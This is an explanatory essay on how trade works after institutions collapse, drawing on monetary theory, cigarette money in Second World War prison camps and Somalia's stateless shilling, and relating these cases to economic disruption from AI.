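# What trade under collapsed institutions teaches about economic resilience during a disruptive AI transition

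## What trade needs from institutions, and the ways those institutions fail

Trade under collapsed institutions is the buying, selling and lending that people do after the banks, currency, courts or government behind it have stopped working. Prisoners of war, depositors locked out of their banks, and merchants in countries without a government have all traded this way. Their experience gives anyone planning for artificial intelligence (AI) that changes an economy quickly some idea of which parts of ordinary commerce people can replace by themselves, and what they lose by doing so. Judging that requires knowing what the institutions do when they work.

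### A swap that fails

*Money in the modern economy*, a Bank of England introduction to money (McLeay, Radia and Thomas, 2014), uses a farmer and a fisherman to explain why people need something beyond barter. The farmer has ripe berries in summer and the fisherman wants some, but the fisherman will have no fish until winter and owns nothing else the farmer wants. They can't swap because barter requires what economists call a double coincidence of wants, meaning that each side wants what the other has at the same time.

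The swap could still happen on credit. The fisherman takes the berries now and gives the farmer an IOU for fish in winter, provided the farmer trusts him or has some way to make him deliver. Money would also work. The fisherman pays with notes he earned from last winter's catch, and the farmer accepts them because he expects the baker to accept them from him. Or the village could keep a ledger of what the fisherman owes and the farmer is owed, and let anyone in credit claim goods from the neighbours. Medieval merchants came fairly close to this. They traded using IOUs, and merchant houses met periodically at fairs to settle them, largely by cancelling debts against each other. McLeay and his co-authors point out that such a system depends on everyone trusting everyone else, including the people whose IOUs their own debtors are holding.

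### Money, clearing, settlement and enforcement

Textbooks list three functions of money. It is a medium of exchange when people accept it as payment because they expect to pass it on, as non-smokers accepted cigarettes in some prisoner-of-war camps during the Second World War. It is a unit of account when people state prices and debts in it, and a store of value when it keeps its worth reasonably well between trades. Something can serve one of these functions without serving the others. A house stores value, but a grocer won't accept it as payment. A British shop could price its goods in dollars while taking only pounds, if its customers were willing to look up the exchange rate each time.

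Most modern money consists of bank deposits, which are debts that banks owe their customers. At the end of 2013, deposits made up 97% of the money that the British public held. Banks make payments from deposits by changing their records. In *The next-generation monetary and financial system* (2025), the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) describes a domestic payment as three changes to accounts: the payer's bank reduces the payer's balance, the payee's bank raises the payee's, and the central bank moves the same sum from the first bank's account to the second's.

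Clearing nets what many parties owe each other, and settlement is the final transfer that ends the debt. *A glossary of terms used in payments and settlement systems*, from the central-bank committee CPMI, has the formal definitions. If customers of Bank A write cheques for £100 to customers of Bank B, and £90 of cheques go the other way, clearing reduces £190 of payments to a single debt of £10 that Bank A owes Bank B. Settlement is the transfer of that £10. Until it happens, Bank B is a creditor of Bank A and risks not being paid.

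Enforcement is whatever makes people keep their agreements. *Governance Institutions and Economic Activity* (Dixit, 2009) describes trade without enforcement as a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would gain from an honest deal but each would gain more by cheating, so fear of being cheated can keep them from trading. Dixit says the institutions that support an economy must protect property, enforce contracts and organise collective action. States are not the only institutions that can do this. Dixit's *Lawlessness and Economics* examines long-term relationships, arbitration, social networks and enforcers for hire as replacements where the law is weak or absent.

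### Money as a record of who gave what

Paper notes are useless in themselves, but the economist Narayana Kocherlakota argued in the 1990s that they give an economy a record. Dentler's lecture notes on the argument, *Money Is Memory* (2026), retell Kocherlakota's example of three men with fruit.

John has apples and wants bananas. Paul wants apples but has no bananas, and George has bananas. Paul buys John's apples, and John uses the money to buy bananas from George. The fruit changes hands as it would if John had given Paul the apples as a present and George had then given John the bananas. The only other change is that George ends up with Paul's money. The money is George's evidence that he has given something and is still owed, while Paul has spent it and can no longer show that anyone owes him anything.

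The gifts depend on a rule that anyone who refuses to give when asked receives nothing from anybody afterwards. People can apply that rule only if they know who has refused. If everyone knows the full history of gifts, John gives Paul the apples because he would not get the bananas if he refused, and the notes are unnecessary.

Kocherlakota (1996) proved this for a large class of economies in *Money is memory*, a staff paper published as a journal article in 1998. He defined money as an object in fixed supply that nobody can consume or use in production, and memory as knowledge of the full histories of everyone with whom a person has had direct or indirect contact. People can use memory to achieve any allocation (who ends up with what) that they can achieve with money. Money can achieve everything that memory can in only some economies, which is why he called money a primitive form of memory.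 His less technical companion article, *The Technological Role of Fiat Money*, applies the argument to the three standard models of money, replacing the notes in each with a historical record known to everyone.

In *The mechanism design approach to monetary theory*, Wallace sketches why the proof works. Who holds money today depends on who held it at the start and what everybody has done since. Someone who knew all of that could work out who would be holding notes and treat those people as if they held them, even if no notes existed.

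A complete record can even do better than money. Dentler shows this in a model where people meet in random pairs, making a good costs ε, consuming the right one is worth u, and β measures patience, the weight a person puts on the next round relative to the present one. Half the people start with a note and nobody may hold two. Trade with notes then requires

β ≥ 6ε / (u + 5ε),

while a public record, backed by the threat that all gifts stop after any refusal, requires only

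β ≥ 3ε / (u + 2ε).

With ε = 0.2 and u = 1, the minimum patience needed to sustain trade is 0.6 with notes and about 0.43 with a record, so people whose patience falls between those values could sustain trade with a record but not with notes. Some of the gap comes from the artificial limit of one note per person.

The theorem's conditions are demanding. The record must be complete, true and known to those who must act on it. People must care enough about later trades, and there must be no known last trade. If there were, whoever held notes on the final day would be stuck with them, so nobody would accept them the day before, or, by the same reasoning, on any earlier day. Gifts would stop for the same reason. The model also assumes that nobody can bind themselves to a future action. The theorem shows only that the good outcome is an equilibrium, in which no one gains by departing from it alone,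 and people may not find it. The theorem does not cover bonds, because a bond is a particular issuer's promise, and someone has to make the issuer pay. A bank deposit is also a promise, so a ledger of deposits needs enforcement as well as accurate entries.

Mismatched wants alone do not explain money. Wallace (2014) remarks that Robinson Crusoe and Friday can want different things at different times, yet few would say they need money, because they know what each other has done. Andolfatto (2012) doubts that a mismatch is necessary at all and argues that the underlying problem is that people cannot commit themselves. The role of memory is also disputed. In the model of *Limited memory and the essentiality of money*, a social norm can achieve the best outcome in a population of any size even when only a small fraction of people have public histories.

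Theory leaves open what people do with a record of past help, and *Money is more than memory* (Bigoni, Camera and Casari, 2020) tested this in the laboratory. Students in groups of eight met anonymously in changing pairs. In each meeting, one student could give up 6 points so that the other received 20 instead of 4, and the roles then alternated. Some groups had neither tokens nor a record. Others had four worthless tokens, and others had a record in the form of a public balance that rose when a player gave help and fell when the player received it. Full cooperation was possible in all three settings. By the last of five games, players new to the experiment helped in 47% of meetings with neither device, 60% with the record and 72% with tokens.

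Tokens did better than recorded balances because players could run out of them. A player who refused to help soon had none left to offer, and others usually turned him away. Balances could fall without limit, so free riders went deep into debit while others kept helping them, and those who helped least earned the most. When Bigoni and colleagues let players create tokens at will, cooperation dropped below the level reached with the record. The experiment does not refute Kocherlakota's theorem, which assumes a complete history, because players could see only whether a partner's balance was positive. But a ledger that people improvise in a crisis is likely to give them similarly little information, and these results suggest that it needs a limit on debt. An earlier experiment, *Money and Trust Among Strangers* (Camera, Casari and colleagues, 2013), found that as groups grew, cooperation fell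 without tokens but held steady with them.

### Five kinds of failure

Banks can shut while they are still solvent, meaning they own more than they owe. In 1970 a labour dispute closed Ireland's main banks for more than six months, and people went on writing cheques. Such a closure removes clearing and settlement, and with them much of the public's liquidity, the money it can spend at once. Depositors' wealth and the unit of account survive. The banks' records still exist, but nobody updates them. *Optimal Allocations With Incomplete Record-Keeping and No Commitment* (Kocherlakota and Wallace, 1996) models a similar situation, in which money circulates alongside a public record that is updated late.

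A currency can lose its value while every bank stays open. According to McLeay and colleagues, German prices doubled 38 times in the five years after the First World War, and something that cost one mark in 1918 would have cost over 300 billion in 1923. A currency in this position first stops working as a store of value, and it can then stop working as a medium of exchange, as the mark did for some Germans, who began to buy and sell in foreign currencies.

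Money can also outlast its issuer. Somali shillings went on circulating after the state and its central bank collapsed in 1991. Without an issuer, though, nobody replaces worn notes, stops forgers or lends in a panic. Kocherlakota's argument helps explain how the notes can survive, since a note that works as a record needs only the next person's acceptance. Private banknotes were more fragile because their value lay in a bank's promise to redeem them. The Suffolk Bank of Boston, which ran a clearing system for New England's notes from 1825 to 1858, stamped the notes of failed banks in red ink to stop people passing them on, according to BIS's *Anchoring trust in money* (2026).

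When courts do not work, businesses cannot rely on them to enforce contracts. Private firms in Vietnam in the 1990s still sold to one another on credit, although few of their managers expected a court to make a customer pay. *Unbundling Institutions* separates the institutions that govern contracts between private parties, such as a debtor and a creditor, from those that protect property. The distinction matters in practice because a seller who cannot sue can ask for cash in advance, but that does not protect him from someone who robs him at gunpoint.

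The last failure is that the state loses its monopoly on force. In eastern Congo, armed groups have stopped miners and traders at roadblocks and charged them to pass. People lose protection, and everything else becomes more expensive, because anyone carrying goods or cash to market must pay for safe passage or risk losing what they carry.

Real collapses combine these failures. Somalia lost its currency issuer, courts and police at roughly the same time, so it is hard to say which loss caused the damage. One failure can also quickly cause another. Sellers accept deposits because they expect other sellers to accept them, and the BIS warns that once this expectation weakens, coordination can collapse suddenly.

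### Why past collapses bear on AI

A disruptive AI transition is a period in which AI changes the economy faster than institutions adapt. These institutions include banks, currencies, courts and police, as well as the jobs and benefit systems that provide most people's income.

No economy has yet completed a disruptive AI transition, so the evidence has to be indirect. Past collapses provide some evidence because a trader's problem depends more on which institutional function is missing than on why it is missing. A shopkeeper who cannot tell whether a payment will settle has to decide whom to trust, whether a strike or a software failure closed the bank. The fallbacks may differ considerably, though, because people can hand over cigarettes or paper notes themselves but can transfer a deposit only if someone can alter the accounts.

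AI could also shut people out of trade even while every bank, court and currency works. If nobody wants John's apples any more, he receives no notes or ledger credit for them, even if the ledger is accurate. Famines are a closer precedent for that kind of loss than bank closures are.

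## Cigarettes as money in a prisoner-of-war camp

Allied officers in prison camps in Italy and Germany during the Second World War had no bank, and within weeks of capture they were pricing food in cigarettes. The German camps had some Reichsmarks, but these bought so little at the canteen that prisoners used them only for gambling debts. Radford (1945), who had been a prisoner until about three months before he wrote, described in *The Economic Organisation of a P.O.W. Camp* how trade in the camps developed and then collapsed.

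The camps normally held between 1,200 and 2,500 people, about 200 to a bungalow. Their captors supplied rations, and the Red Cross sent cigarettes and parcels of tinned milk, jam, butter, biscuits, corned beef, chocolate and sugar. Everyone got roughly the same amount. Private parcels brought clothes, toiletries and more cigarettes, and some men received many more private parcels than others.

### From gifts to a price list

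Prisoners at first gave away what they did not want, but soon began swapping instead, which seemed fairer because everybody had the same small supply. A non-smoker would trade his cigarettes for a smoking friend's chocolate. The swaps became more complicated after the first parcels reached a transit camp in Italy. Prisoners told of a padre who went around the camp with a tin of cheese and five cigarettes and came back with a whole parcel as well as the cheese and cigarettes. Radford saw some truth in the story, because few men visited other bungalows and prices varied from one to the next.

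Rough exchange rates formed within a week or two. One man's ration of cigarettes was worth several rations of chocolate, while tinned carrots were worth almost nothing. Sikh prisoners, who had been swapping tinned beef for practically any other food, began to insist on jam and margarine. By the end of a month, when the men reached their permanent camp, they knew the relative values of all the goods and stated them in cigarettes. This saved a good deal of arithmetic, because ten goods have 45 exchange rates among them but only nine prices when one of the ten is used as the measure.

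In the permanent camp, sellers at first walked through the bungalows shouting offers such as cheese for seven cigarettes. An Exchange and Mart board in each bungalow later replaced the shouting. A prisoner wrote down his name, room number and what he wanted or offered, then crossed out the entry after making a deal. The entries gave everyone a fair idea of prices. Non-smokers now accepted cigarettes too, planning to spend them elsewhere. Cigarettes were therefore the unit of account before everyone would take them as payment.

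In the permanent camps in Germany, representatives of the senior British officer also ran a non-profit shop. Prisoners left surplus clothing, toiletries and food there for sale at fixed prices. Shirts sold for 80 cigarettes on average, ranging from 60 to 120 depending on quality and age. The shop did not allow barter. It borrowed its starting capital from the bulk store of Red Cross cigarettes and repaid the loan from a small commission on its first sales.

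### Middlemen and credit

A middleman earns the difference between what one person will accept and what another will pay, but only while the two don't know about each other. Transit camps suited middlemen because there were no notice boards and few prisoners knew where anyone else slept. The price of a tin of salmon could vary by two cigarettes in 20 between one end of a hut and the other.

The transit camp at Moosburg in Bavaria held up to 50,000 prisoners of many nationalities, and the guards confined the British to their compound. Prisoners could bribe a sentry with a few cigarettes to let one or two men out. Those who reached the French trading centre found that coffee extract, fairly cheap among the tea-drinking English, sold for a high price there, and some made small fortunes. The other prisoners resented this, so the British gave each group of beds a quota of goods to offer and let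 only accredited representatives deal with the French.

Competition also reduced such profits. One man who spoke Urdu bought meat from the Sikhs and sold them butter and jam. As others joined the trade, prices in the Indian wing moved towards those elsewhere, but never matched them, because most prisoners still could not talk to the sellers. The boards narrowed price gaps more generally by letting anyone compare offers, though a very diligent trader could still make a living. One toured every board several times a day, looking for goods offered for less than somebody else would pay. He also bought rations on issue day and held them until the price rose just before the next issue. With about 50 cigarettes of capital, he earned enough to smoke steadily.

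Boards could do little about price differences between one day and another, and the middlemen who traded on those differences were in effect lenders. Bread arrived on Mondays and Thursdays, and the price of a ration rose from seven cigarettes to at least eight by the night before the next issue. Sellers offered "bread now" and "bread Monday" at different prices. A treacle ration might cost four cigarettes at once or five if the buyer paid a week later, which is interest of 25% a week.

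A trader called Sam bought sugar forward. Sugar came on Saturdays, and on Tuesdays Radford and a friend would sell Sam their next ration. He advanced as much of the price as he could spare, wrote the deal in a book and collected the sugar on Saturday. Sam risked his customers failing to deliver and prices dropping before he could resell. Price changes ruined him. Treacle became cheaper while he held a large stock, and an unexpected arrival of parcels then upset prices again. He paid everyone in full out of his capital and went out of business.

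No court could enforce any of these debts. Sam honoured his, but when supplies fell in August 1944 and bread became more expensive, prisoners broke several standing bread-for-cigarettes contracts.

### How bad cigarettes drove out good ones

Gresham's law is the principle that bad money drives out good. It applies when people accept two kinds of money at the same value although one is worth more for some other purpose. In the camp, a cigarette of any brand had the same value in trade, so prisoners smoked the popular brands and spent the poor ones.

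Hand-rolled cigarettes were an example of the law. The Red Cross sometimes issued pipe tobacco instead of cigarettes, at a rate of 25 cigarettes to the ounce, and prisoners traded at the same rate. But an ounce made 30 hand-rolled cigarettes. A man could swap 25 machine-made cigarettes for an ounce of tobacco, roll 30 and, as long as sellers counted each as one cigarette, buy a fifth more. Prisoners therefore broke up machine-made cigarettes and re-rolled the tobacco, and machine-made cigarettes virtually disappeared from trade.

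Sellers learned to examine each cigarette, and they refused thin ones or asked for extra to make up the weight. Nobody could safely quote a price in hand-rolled cigarettes. A currency that sellers must inspect before every sale has lost much of its advantage over barter.

### When to spend a cigarette and when to smoke it

Even sound cigarettes were an unstable currency because prisoners smoked them. The Red Cross issued 25 or 50 per man per week, and the currency worked well while these arrived on time and prisoners had some in reserve. When the issue stopped, stocks soon ran out, prices fell and prisoners went back to barter. Private parcels arrived mostly once a quarter, when the Red Cross had transport for them, and could bring in several hundred thousand cigarettes in a fortnight. A camp of 2,000 men drawing 50 each a week would normally have received 200,000 in that time, so a large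 delivery could more than double the inflow. Prices soared and then fell again, slowly at first, as the men smoked the new supply.

Expectations also affected prices. Before breakfast one morning in March 1945, a rumour spread that parcels and cigarettes had arrived. Within ten minutes Radford sold a treacle ration for four cigarettes, though nobody had wanted it for three. By ten o'clock the prisoners knew the rumour was false, and nobody else bought treacle that day, even for two.

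In August 1944 the supplies of food parcels and cigarettes both halved. Food prices fell a little, although prisoners had expected them to stay the same because there was half as much money for half as much food. Smokers were less willing to cut down on cigarettes than on food, so the number of cigarettes left for trade fell by more than half.

Economists have since modelled the choice between smoking a cigarette and spending it. In the model of Burdett, Trejos and Wright (2001), *Cigarette Money*, a commodity's chance of becoming money depends on how specialised people are, how hard it is to trade, what the goods are like and how much paper money there is. The value of a cigarette as a smoke determines what it buys in only some of the model's equilibria. An earlier version, *Cigarette Money* (1999), also let the commodity vary in quality and examined the implications for Gresham's law.

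Rupert, Schindler and colleagues (2000), in *The Search-Theoretic Approach to Monetary Economics*, solved a related model that gives the limits explicitly. People meet in random pairs. Making a good costs c, and consuming a good one wants is worth u. A fraction M of people hold one unit of money each, r measures impatience, and y is the chance that somebody whose goods you want also wants yours. The money itself yields its holder a benefit γ per period, which is negative if storing it is a nuisance. With a period scaled so that a trader meets on average one person who makes something he wants, money can circulate only if

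rc − (1 − M)(1 − y)(u − c) ≤ γ ≤ ru + [M + (1 − M)y](u − c).

Nobody accepts the money below the lower limit, and nobody spends it above the upper limit. With u = 1, c = 0.2, r = 0.05, M = 0.5 and y = 0.1, the limits are −0.35 and 0.49, so an object can serve as money even if it is somewhat burdensome, but not if it is very desirable. The model fits cigarettes only loosely, because enjoying its money doesn't use it up, whereas a cigarette can be smoked only once.

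*Une théorie de l'élection de la cigarette comme monnaie* (Bignon 2004) models cigarettes as a commodity money that depends on the demand for smoking. Non-smokers will accept cigarettes if enough other people want to smoke them, but smokers will spend them only if they do not value smoking too highly. These conditions are in tension, and the camp met both only while deliveries were regular. A prisoner with a full packet could trade a few cigarettes for jam, but once deliveries stopped, he was more likely to smoke the ones he had left, just when the camp most needed them in circulation.

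### A paper currency backed by food

Around D-Day, in June 1944, food and cigarettes were plentiful, and the camp's entertainments committee opened a restaurant with a band and variety acts. The restaurant depended on prisoners selling it food, so the next shortage of cigarettes would have hurt it badly. To protect it, the restaurant and the shop organised a paper currency called the Bully Mark, after bully beef. The shop bought food for the restaurant with the notes, and prisoners could spend them at either place like cigarettes. Food backed every note in full, because the organisers expected the camp to break up soon, when they would have to redeem all the notes.

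At first one Bully Mark was worth one cigarette, and for a short time it looked as if the notes might replace cigarettes as money. But the shop had tied the notes to food and had no way of tying them to cigarettes. For example, it issued 45 marks against a tin of milk. Cutting the price of milk to 40 marks would have left five marks with no food backing them, so the shop had to keep its prices in marks fixed. When food became cheaper in cigarettes, the mark therefore lost value too. If a tin priced at 45 marks fetched only 36 cigarettes outside the shop, a mark was worth four-fifths of a cigarette.

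The notes fell to four-fifths of their value after the August cuts, and later fell further. The restaurant had closed for a while after Allied planes bombed the camp. Even after it reopened, prisoners did not want to exchange scarce food for notes they could spend only on snacks and tea, so the restaurant received less of the food it needed. The shop filled up with dried fruit, chocolate and sugar, which were losing their value elsewhere. Notes could now buy only what other people didn't want, and soon nobody outside the restaurant would accept them.

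Radford insisted that the Bully Mark had been sound, and in the accounting sense he was right, because every holder eventually got full value in cups of coffee or prunes. The organisers had guaranteed that the notes were worth something, but not that holders could spend them on what they wanted. Holders were in a similar position to depositors who can't withdraw their money because a solvent bank is closed.

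### Price control

The shop also tried to fix prices, partly to support the Bully Mark. People were unlikely to trust the notes unless they exchanged for cigarettes at about par, which required steady food prices in cigarettes. The medical officer also favored fixed prices, because he feared that some men were selling so much food that they would damage their health. Woolley (2010), in *The POW Economy Explained*, treats smoking as perhaps the most serious source of inequality in the camp, since heavy smokers who traded away food risked malnutrition. After several men became malnourished this way, the camp at one point banned all trade in German rations because they were using up the hospital's food reserves.

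The authorities drew up a scale of recommended prices, based partly on the market and partly on the medical officer's advice. They could strike out any advertisement on the boards priced more than 5% above or below the scale. Most prisoners approved. They believed that everything had a just price, which was roughly what it fetched when cigarettes were plentiful, and they blamed middlemen for price cuts.

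The scale worked while the restaurant was buying heavily at close to the recommended prices. After August it failed, partly because the general level of prices fell and the authorities were late to lower the scale. The bigger problem was that relative prices had changed. German margarine and jam, worthless while Canadian butter and marmalade were plentiful, now had buyers, and bread rose in price while chocolate and sugar fell. The authorities could not easily follow these changes because the prices of foods in Bully Marks were fixed. They moved the whole scale up and down but barely changed the proportions between its prices.

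Each fall in prices took a similar course. Sellers first held to the recommended price and found no buyers. Trade then revived at lower prices on the black market. The authorities crossed out more and more advertisements, but gave up once public opinion turned against the recommended prices.

### The winter of 1945

Red Cross cigarettes ran out in January 1945 and food parcels in February. Prisoners had very little food, yet smokers traded it for very few cigarettes. By then, the value of smoking a cigarette seems to have set its price, as in some of the equilibria in *Cigarette Money*. When the shop distributed its capital of several thousand cigarettes, prices hardly moved. Small deliveries, such as twelve cigarettes and a sixth of a parcel per man, set off brief bursts of trading.

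Trade shrank, and a growing share of it was barter. Laundries closed or asked for pounds or Reichsmarks, and food and cigarettes sold for high prices in pounds, which was unheard of before. Unaccepted offers covered the notice boards. The German soldier who drove the ration wagon would swap a loaf for a bar of chocolate when bread cost about 40 cigarettes in the camp and chocolate 15. Prisoners who knew this bought chocolate and sold bread, but he never brought enough loaves to bring camp prices into line with his rate. Prices were completely unstable by April, and American troops arrived on the 12th.

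The market failed once cigarettes and parcels stopped coming, even though the men still had their boards, their shop and their habit of trading. Good organisation had made exchange cheap and fair but could not replace supplies from outside.

### Did the prisoners invent their money?

The camp is a narrow case in other ways. Captors and the Red Cross fed the men, so for most of the period no one had to trade to avoid hunger. The men produced almost nothing and mainly sold services, such as laundry at two cigarettes a garment and pastel portraits at thirty. One ran a coffee stall but eventually went out of business owing several hundred cigarettes. The men also still obeyed military rank, while prisoners elsewhere could not count on such order. At Andersonville, an American Civil War prison, gangs of captives robbed other prisoners. The evidence therefore covers trade among people who were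 fed and fairly safe, and we can't infer from it how a population without wages or police would manage.

Textbooks have used the camp as an example of how money begins. In the account usually traced to the nineteenth-century economist Carl Menger, people who barter gradually come to use whichever good is easiest to sell as money, without anyone deciding that they should. An essay from AIER, an American economic research institute, calls the camp a rough approximation of that story. Berg (2013) disagrees in *Was “Cigarette-Money” in World War II POW Camps a Case of Commodity…*, citing the legal historian Desan's (2010) argument in *Coin Reconsidered* that communities have to create the conditions for a market. They must decide who owns what and who pays for order, and they must prevent theft. The prisoners never faced those decisions because the guards and the Red Cross had settled them.

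Berg is right that the market depended on outside power, but this does not mean that outside power made cigarettes into money. The guards' own currency was available in the camp and hardly circulated. The Bully Mark was backed by the senior officer's shop, and it also lost out to cigarettes. Outsiders contributed a regular supply of small, uniform objects that many people wanted, and Desan is fair in saying that this made cigarettes unusually suitable as money.

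Berg also argues that guards took cigarettes as bribes, which supported the currency the way taxes support a government's money. This is less persuasive, because a tax forces nearly everyone to obtain the currency. In Radford's account, prisoners paid bribes only occasionally, for things like a visit to another compound or greasepaint for the theatre, and the wagon driver wanted chocolate rather than cigarettes. Demand from smokers is enough to explain why non-smokers accepted cigarettes. Berg also wrongly places his American prisoners in a Bavarian Stalag, whereas Radford described officers' camps and only passed through Moosburg, but this mistake does not affect the argument much.

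His simplest objection, and the hardest to answer, is that the prisoners had used money all their lives, so they were rebuilding something familiar. We therefore cannot learn from the camp how people who had never seen money would come to use it. This limitation matters a great deal for the history of money, but hardly at all for a modern economy whose payment system has failed, because everyone in it will also remember using money.

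Cigarettes also circulated as money outside the camps, in occupied Germany after the war, although no state issued them and paying with them was illegal. *Cigarette Money and Black Market Prices around the 1948 German Miracle* (Bignon, 2009) compares black-market prices in 120 Bavarian districts. In July 1947 cigarettes had a price in all 120, and American dollars in only 66. Cigarette prices also varied least between districts, with a standard deviation of 21.5% of the mean, against around 30% for dollars and more than 77% for meat. Someone who travelled to buy food therefore ran less risk of losing value by carrying cigarettes than by carrying anything else in the sample.

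This supports the view that a commodity can become money without an authority's help, and even against its wishes. But the Germans, like the prisoners, were already familiar with money and relied on outsiders, mainly American soldiers, for cigarettes. They used cigarettes differently from the prisoners. A newspaper reported in 1947 that cigarettes were too expensive for the average German to smoke, and Bignon cites an estimate that a cigarette changed hands a hundred times before anyone lit it.

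## When a currency loses its issuer or its value

Somalia lost its government in January 1991, when rebels overran Mogadishu and President Siad Barre fled. The central bank collapsed in the fighting. Its paper notes had no use except as money, yet Somalis went on accepting them for 35 years, along with huge numbers of forgeries. In April 2026, traders in Mogadishu stopped taking them, although the exchange rate had barely moved since the end of 2025.

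### Notes without a central bank

Fiat money is paper money that nobody promises to redeem. Economists usually explain its value by government support, since a government can collect taxes in its notes or make creditors accept them. Luther and White, in *Positively Valued Fiat Money after the Sovereign Disappears*, tested this explanation on Somalia, leaving out any period in which a regional government might have supported the shilling. Somaliland, which declared independence in the northwest in May 1991, may have supported it by accepting shillings for taxes until January 1995, when it began recognising only its own currency. Puntland, an autonomous region formed in the northeast in August 1998, imported and issued shilling notes itself. The shilling still circulated in the remaining periods, January to May 1991 and January 1995 to August 1998, when no government of any kind supported it.

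Luther and White attribute the shilling's survival to habit. In the models they draw on, a certain share of the population works for the government and always accepts the official money. They conclude that the shilling needed some of these people to get into circulation, but none to stay there after years of use. Somalis had used shillings for almost thirty years, and the design of the notes had changed little. Each trader knew that others had accepted shillings the day before, so none had a reason to be the first to refuse them. Dollars, Ethiopian birr and Saudi riyals circulated too, but none was as familiar to everybody.

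A rival explanation is that Somalis may have expected some future central bank to honour the old notes. Koning (2017), in *Bringing back the Somali shilling*, thinks this fits the facts equally well. Such hopes were common if the economist Jamil Mubarak is right about why the forgeries succeeded. In his account, as retold in *Orphaned currency* (2013), warlords forced people to take the new notes, offered them at an initial discount of 5%, and claimed that they were debts of the central bank, which many people believed somebody would eventually have to honour.

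The design of the notes also mattered. According to Mises Wiki's *Somali shilling*, a newly designed note that appeared in northern Mogadishu in 1992 circulated mainly within one clan, while forgeries of the old designs spread widely. This doesn't settle whether people accepted the old designs out of habit or because they thought a future central bank would be most likely to honour them.

### The cost of a forgery

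Nobody could stop private importers from ordering shillings abroad. In 1996 the Mogadishu faction leader Mohamed Farah Aideed ordered about 165 billion shillings from a banknote company in Ottawa, and businessmen in the city imported another 60 billion in 2001. Luther and White cite an estimate of 481 billion shillings in unofficial notes since 1991, which would be worth only about $15.5 million at the 2026 exchange rate. People could easily tell the copies from the originals but accepted both at the same value.

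Falling profits eventually limited imports of copied notes, as Luther (2015) explains in *The monetary mechanism of stateless Somalia*. Suppose a 1,000-shilling note buys 10 US cents' worth of goods, and a copy costs 3 cents to print and ship. Someone who imports a million copies makes $70,000 if he can spend them before prices rise. As others do the same, the extra notes push up prices in shillings, so each note buys less. Once a note is worth 3 cents, there is no profit left and imports stop. By Luther's figures, the 1,000-shilling note, the largest, fell from 30 cents in 1991 to 3 cents in 2008, and its value eventually settled at the cost of producing another.

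The shilling could fall abruptly. ReliefWeb reported that in one week importers flew in some 60 billion shillings and the rate in Mogadishu's main market went from 15,000 to 19,800 to the dollar, which cut the value of a 1,000-shilling note from 6.7 cents to 5.1. Schools were losing pupils because parents could no longer afford even nominal fees.

The average Somali accepted only denominations issued before 1991, according to a summary of Luther's dissertation from George Mason University (2012), so a forger could not earn back the cost of printing larger ones. A 100,000-shilling note costs about as much to print as a 1,000-shilling one, and at 33,000 shillings to the dollar it would have been worth $3 instead of 3 cents. If Somalis had accepted such notes, importers would have kept bringing them in until each was worth only 3 cents, at 3.3 million shillings to the dollar, and somebody would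 then have printed a larger one. *A Case of Private Supply of Money in Stateless Somalia* (Mubarak, 2002) likewise found that importers did not dare add zeros, and that this kept prices from rising without limit.

If D is the largest denomination of shilling note that people accept, and c is the cost in dollars of copying that note, the exchange rate settles near D/c shillings to the dollar. With D = 1,000 and c = 0.03, the rate is about 33,000.

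Mubarak says that forgery turned the shilling into pure commodity money, which goes a little too far. Cigarettes used as money keep some value because people smoke them, but a note that people refuse is scrap paper, whatever it cost to print. The cost of a copy set a maximum for the note's value but no minimum. Once a note was worth only what a copy cost, importers had little reason to bring in new ones, which probably helps explain why the notes in use became so worn.

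### The refusal of April 2026

The shilling was weakening slowly before the refusal. The Central Bank of Somalia's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives an average rate of 25,761 to the dollar in 2020 and 30,103 in 2025. Even the largest depreciation in a decade, in 2025, was only 7.1%. In April 2026 the rate was a little over 31,000, according to TRT Afrika's *Mogadishu defends Somali shilling after widespread rejection as legal tender*. At that rate a 1,000-shilling note was worth about 3.2 cents, roughly what Luther found for 2008, so a stable value had not been enough to keep the note accepted.

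On 13 April, Dawan Africa's *Mogadishu traders ditch Somali shilling for dollars, mobile payments* (2026) reported that larger businesses had refused shillings first and smaller vendors had followed. Shopkeepers said they could not use shillings to restock. Bus drivers turned away passengers who had only shillings that same day, according to Radio Dalsan's *Last Shilling Standing* (2026). Traders blamed the torn and filthy condition of the notes. A video of a tailor mending one had spread online some weeks earlier. By one estimate, nearly 98% of the notes were counterfeit, but that had been common knowledge for years.

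Notes do not all wear out in one week, so the timing also depended on traders having an alternative. By then mobile money, which people send by phone and mostly hold in dollars, had taken over many everyday purchases, and the central bank names it as a cause of the weaker shilling. Habit had sustained the shilling because nobody wanted to be the first to refuse it, but a wholesaler could now refuse worn notes without losing many customers. Shopkeepers who bought from him could no longer pay him with those notes, so they had a reason to refuse them too, and their customers had the same reason a day later.

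Traders had refused shillings before, on a smaller scale. During the Mogadishu food riots of 2008, wholesale money changers rejected older 1,000-shilling notes while newer ones still circulated, according to Frontline Club's *Demonstrations against the Dollar*. A shopkeeper shot a protester dead. In mid-2017, businesses in the town of Adado stopped taking shillings altogether because of counterfeits, and one man told Radio Ergo (2019) that he had lost 55 million shillings, then worth about $2,000.

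On 15 April Mogadishu's mayor responded by declaring it a crime to refuse shillings, ordering money changers to trade them and requiring people to pay local taxes in them, according to Dawan Africa (2026). The authorities in Jowhar, north of the capital, also threatened legal action. On 17 April crowds in the city of Baidoa demanded that somebody enforce the currency's use. Dawan Africa's *Protests erupt in Baidoa over rejection of Somali shilling* (2026) quotes a protester who said his money had worked two days before.

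The tax order came close to testing the theory that taxes give money its value, and the order failed. By June the refusal had spread to many regions. Supporters of the theory could fairly reply that the taxes were too small. The models that Luther and White use also require a government large enough to matter. The federal government's entire domestic revenue in 2025 was $404 million, about 3% of GDP, and the mayor controlled only a city's share of that small tax system.

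### Who lost, and what replaced the notes

Most of the losses fell on people who saved in cash because they had no alternative. Radio Ergo's *Small family savings evaporate overnight as Somali 1,000 shilling notes rejected* (2026) describes Habibo Abdirahman Ali, a mother of seven who sold fresh produce in a Mogadishu camp for displaced people. She had 5 million shillings, about $160 or 25 days' takings, and closed her shop on 17 April when no supplier would accept them. Two of her daughters left school. A man who had earned $5 or $6 a day counting notes for money changers had been without work since 11 April.

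Debts made matters worse. Radio Ergo's *Shillings turn to trash in the hands of Somali small traders* (2026) describes a shopkeeper in Baidoa, Abdirashid Adow Abdi, who held 70 million shillings and owed 45 million. On paper he could repay everyone, but his notes were no longer any use for paying his debts, even though the debts were still counted in shillings. He could not change the notes into dollars or buy stock with them either, and his creditors went on demanding payment.

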